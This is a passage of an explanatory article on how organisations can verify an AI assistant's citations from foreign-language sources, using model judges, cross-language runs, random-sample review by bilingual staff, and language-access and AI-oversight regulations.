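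For an important report, it would be better for the second model to answer the question itself. It could read the Russian story without seeing the report and say whether Russia will extend the quota. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that their method identifies errors less accurately than methods in which the second model writes its own answer. Those methods need 10 to 100 times as much computing, which is a lot for a service with millions of users but hardly matters when checking three sentences about wheat.

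### What an 81.5% accurate judge would miss

Suppose a company has 1,000 citations, 100 of which don't support their sentences. It checks them with a judge that is right 81.5% of the time, roughly GPT-5 Mini's accuracy against human assessors in RAGTIME.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation does not support the sentence | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| Citation supports the sentence | 167 | 733 | 900 |
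| Total | 249 | 751 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 citations, the judge flags about 249, but only a third of those are unsupported, and it misses about 18 bad ones. Most flags are false alarms because good citations outnumber bad ones nine to one. A better assistant would produce fewer bad citations, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. If only 20 of the 1,000 were bad, the judge would flag about 198, of which 16 would be real errors.

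This assumes that the judge is equally accurate on supported and unsupported citations, and that it is as accurate on the company's documents as it was on RAGTIME's news stories. It also assumes that the human assessors are always right. The 81.5% is an average, and the judge could easily do much worse in one of the languages.

A bilingual reviewer who read only the flagged citations would do a quarter of the work and find 82 of the 100 errors, even with two false alarms for every real error. The error rate among the citations that the judge passed would be 2.4%, compared with 10% overall. The judge is much less useful to an analyst with no reviewer, because she could not tell which third of the 249 flags are correct.

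### Shared errors and the language of the instruction

A second model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the assistant. Suppose each misreads ten sentences out of 100. If their errors are unrelated, they will both misread only about one sentence. But if half of each model's errors are in the same difficult sentences, they will both misread at least five, and the second model may approve the assistant's mistakes in them.

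Choosing a model from another developer should reduce this overlap, although models from different developers learn from many of the same web pages. One RAGTIME system checked its own citations with a Llama model, and it got a very high score from a Llama judge but a much lower one from people. But a shared origin doesn't always make a judge lenient. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) used a judge developed from a Qwen model, and the judge scored that model's free-text answers more harshly than any other model's.

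Their main experiment tested whether the language of an instruction affects how a model assesses its own answers. Ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered questions in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. The team then asked each model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to the word "True". They did this with the instruction in each of the six languages, keeping the question and answer the same.

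Calibration error is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap is 30 points. The average gap was between 27 and 37 points on the three sets of questions, so the models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy in any language. Changing only the language of the instruction moved the gap by up to 4 points. The gap was smallest with French instructions and largest with Korean or Chinese ones.

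A shift of 4 points is small next to an error of 30, and the models' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones hardly changed. But confidence in individual answers could change greatly. One correct French answer had a confidence of 1.00 with instructions in English or French and less than 0.001 with instructions in Chinese or Hindi.

If a company sends every answer below 80% confidence to a reviewer, translating the instruction could change which answers the reviewer sees, even though the answers are the same. The company should keep the instruction in one language and choose the cut-off using answers that people have already graded. Yeom and colleagues studied small models assessing their own answers, without documents. A large model that checks another model's citations may behave differently, so these figures are a reason to test such a model but can't be used to estimate its errors.

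### Comparing answers from different languages

To look for evidence that the report doesn't cite, such as the story about Egypt's cancelled tender, the analyst could have the assistant research her question several times with different sources:

1. She asks, in English, whether Egypt is buying wheat and at what price.
2. One run uses only Arabic sources, another only English ones and a third only Russian ones.
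3. Each run writes an answer in English, with evidence records, without access to the other answers.
4. A program lists the claims that conflict or that appear in only one answer, and a bilingual reviewer starts with those.

A run limited to Arabic sources is more likely to reach the second Arabic newspaper than one that can switch to English after finding a single story. If the Arabic-only run still missed the cancellation, the English trade press might have reported it. Either way, the analyst would see two answers in English, one with the tender open and the other with it cancelled.

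The question stays in English in every run. Models tend to favour sources in the language of the question, so changing both the question's language and the sources' language would make a disagreement between runs harder to interpret. Users can restrict ChatGPT's deep research to chosen sites, so the analyst could approximate an Arabic run with a list of Arabic news sites. Somebody who knows the Arabic press would have to choose the sites.

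The evidence for this method is indirect. Separate runs would expose the kind of contradiction that models rarely mentioned in Östling and Kurfalı's experiment. They would also have shown that the Hindi and English sources on Indian merchant mariners gave different figures, but not which figure to use.

Agreement between the runs would be weaker evidence than it seems, because news agencies sell the same story in several languages. The Russian, English and Arabic answers might all go back to one ministry press release. In NewsGuard's audit, chatbots cited both the Chinese state news agency and an English-language site with links to Chinese state media, and a comparison across languages could have counted those as two independent sources. Each evidence record should therefore include the source that the story credits, so that three copies of a press release count once, although this doesn't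 help when a newspaper hides where its story came from.

Many disagreements would also be harmless. One story might count Russia's exports by calendar year and another from July to June, or one might be a week older than the other. Dates and definitions in the records would explain some of these, but the analyst would still have more to sort through than with a single answer. She should not settle the rest by majority vote, because two English pages that repeat an old report could outvote the only newspaper that had somebody at the tender.

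### Bilingual reviewers for a sample

Bilingual reviewers in most organisations would not have time to read every citation. They can instead read a random sample to estimate how often the assistant is wrong, and the riskiest cases to catch the errors that would do the most damage.

Suppose that reviewers check 60 citations, drawn at random from everything a company's assistant produced in a year, and find no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If a share p of all the citations is wrong, the chance that 60 random ones are all right is:

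(1 − p)⁶⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, so the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below that. The table gives the corresponding 95% limits for other results.

| Citations checked | Errors found | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

The calculation assumes that every citation had the same chance of selection, that one error doesn't make another more likely, that the 60 are a small part of the total and that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only three-quarters of the errors, the limit rises from 4.9% to about 6.5%. If all 60 citations come from two reports on the same subject, a single misunderstanding could affect dozens of them, so the sample contains much less information than 60 independent citations would.

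The limit also applies to all the languages together. If the 60 citations are divided equally among six languages, only ten are in Arabic, and the limit for Arabic alone is 26%. A company needs roughly as many checks for Oshindonga as for Russian to reach the same limit, unless it has so few Oshindonga citations that somebody can read them all. It also needs a new sample whenever the developer replaces the model.

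Checking a small random sample by hand can reveal large errors in a model's grading. Yeom and colleagues used a model as the judge because they had over a million answers to grade. They also graded a random sample of 1,080 answers by hand, without seeing the judge's grades. (They later excluded the answers of one model that they had to run again.) On multiple-choice questions, the judge accepted 66.0% of the sampled answers, while the human graders accepted 37.9%.

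The team replaced the judge for these questions with a simple program that compared the chosen option with the answer key. Models scored 3.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones when the judge graded them, and 19.8 points higher when the program did. Some of the Hindi questions had badly translated options, so the true difference is probably smaller than 19.8 points. But without the sample, the team would have reported that the models were almost as accurate in Hindi as in English. On free-text questions, the judge erred the other way and was 6 to 8 points too strict.

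A random sample can't guarantee that a particular report is accurate. An assistant with a 1% error rate can still reverse the meaning of the one sentence that a trader acts on, so reviewers should also read the citations that the main conclusions depend on. They could then check claims that contain a negation, a quantity or a date; citations that the second model has flagged; and sources in languages that models read badly.

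Citations chosen for review because they are risky should not count towards the assistant's overall error rate. If reviewers find 2 errors in 60 random citations and 10 in 40 risky ones, combining the two samples gives 12%, but the best estimate for the assistant as a whole is 2 out of 60, or 3.3%.

Reviewers also need to sample the citations that the second model passed, since nobody would otherwise discover what it misses. In the example with 1,000 citations, 18 of the 751 that passed were bad. A random sample of 60 from those 751 would contain no bad citations about 23% of the time, so finding none would be weak evidence that the second model had caught them all.

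Bilingual reviewers make mistakes too. When RAGTIME's organisers checked some of their assessors' decisions, the organisers agreed with the assessors about as often as GPT-5 Mini had. A company could have two people judge some of the same citations separately, or insert a few known errors, as the Oshindonga project plans to do with its translations. Either check would add to the cost, but without one the company would not know what share of errors its reviewers catch.

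### Rules that require a competent reader

An organisation may not pay for any of this unless somebody makes it. In US health care, a federal regulation already does for some translations. The text, 45 CFR 92.201, is in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online collection of federal regulations. If a health programme covered by the rule uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result in any of these cases:

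- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The eCFR text is current to 20 July 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but not section 92.201. In its *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), the US health department (HHS) lists the affected provisions, which concern gender identity, and states that the others remain in force.

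The rule clearly covers a doctor who uses software to translate discharge instructions, and she could not satisfy it with a backtranslation or a quality score. Knowing both languages may not be enough either. Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* quotes HHS guidance that someone who speaks English and the patient's language "may not be qualified as an interpreter".

The rule fits the analyst's position less well. A hospital's assistant might read a patient's Ukrainian medical records and answer the doctor's questions in English. The rule isn't limited to translations out of English, so it could arguably cover a machine translation of the records. But if the assistant reads the Ukrainian directly and writes only a summary, there may be no translation to review.

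The rule could also delay care. A patient who needs instructions at night may not be able to wait for a qualified translator. For spoken interpreting, the same section lets an unqualified adult help temporarily in an emergency, and a qualified interpreter then confirms or supplements what was said, but the section has no similar exception for machine translation. Regulators could add one and require a translator to check the text afterwards.

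The European Union's AI Act has a much broader requirement for human oversight, but it doesn't mention the language of sources. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises as overtrust in AI outputs.

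Suppose a high-risk system summarises Tigrinya documents in German for an official deciding an asylum claim. She can interpret the German correctly, remain aware that she may trust it too much, and still not know whether the summary matches the documents. Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", so the provider could argue that it had done enough.

The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". A regulator could reasonably decide that competence includes being able to read the evidence, or having a colleague who can. But the text doesn't require that interpretation, and an employer could equally argue that training on the software is enough.

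Neither duty applies yet. Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A report on wheat prices probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

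The Act contains a more specific check that lawmakers could copy. If a high-risk system for remote biometric identification matches somebody's face, the organisation generally can't act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, migration and asylum authorities can be exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. A similar rule for foreign-language evidence might require one person who knows the language to read the source and confirm the claim before an official relies on it.

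Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires whoever adds a quotation, or a claim that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, to cite a reliable source that "directly supports" it. A reader who doubts a citation can add a tag asking for the source's exact words, which are in effect the first line of an evidence record. Capipedia's *Template:Request quotation/doc*, a copy of the tag's instructions, recommends the tag particularly for sources that are offline, hard to obtain or in a foreign language.

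This works only if someone becomes suspicious. The false citations in the Open Knowledge Association's translations remained partly because the articles around them looked fine, and the wheat analyst has no particular reason to doubt a fluent sentence about a Russian quota. Her employer would do better to require the quotation from the start for any claim that a conclusion depends on.

Under any of these rules, a reviewer can sign the form without doing the check. The association's translators were already supposed to check every reference. An employer can make this harder by asking the reviewer to copy the supporting passage from the source into the evidence record and give its location. For the sentence about the Russian quota, the reviewer would have to copy eight words, the second of which is *не* ("not"), and would be less likely to miss the negation.
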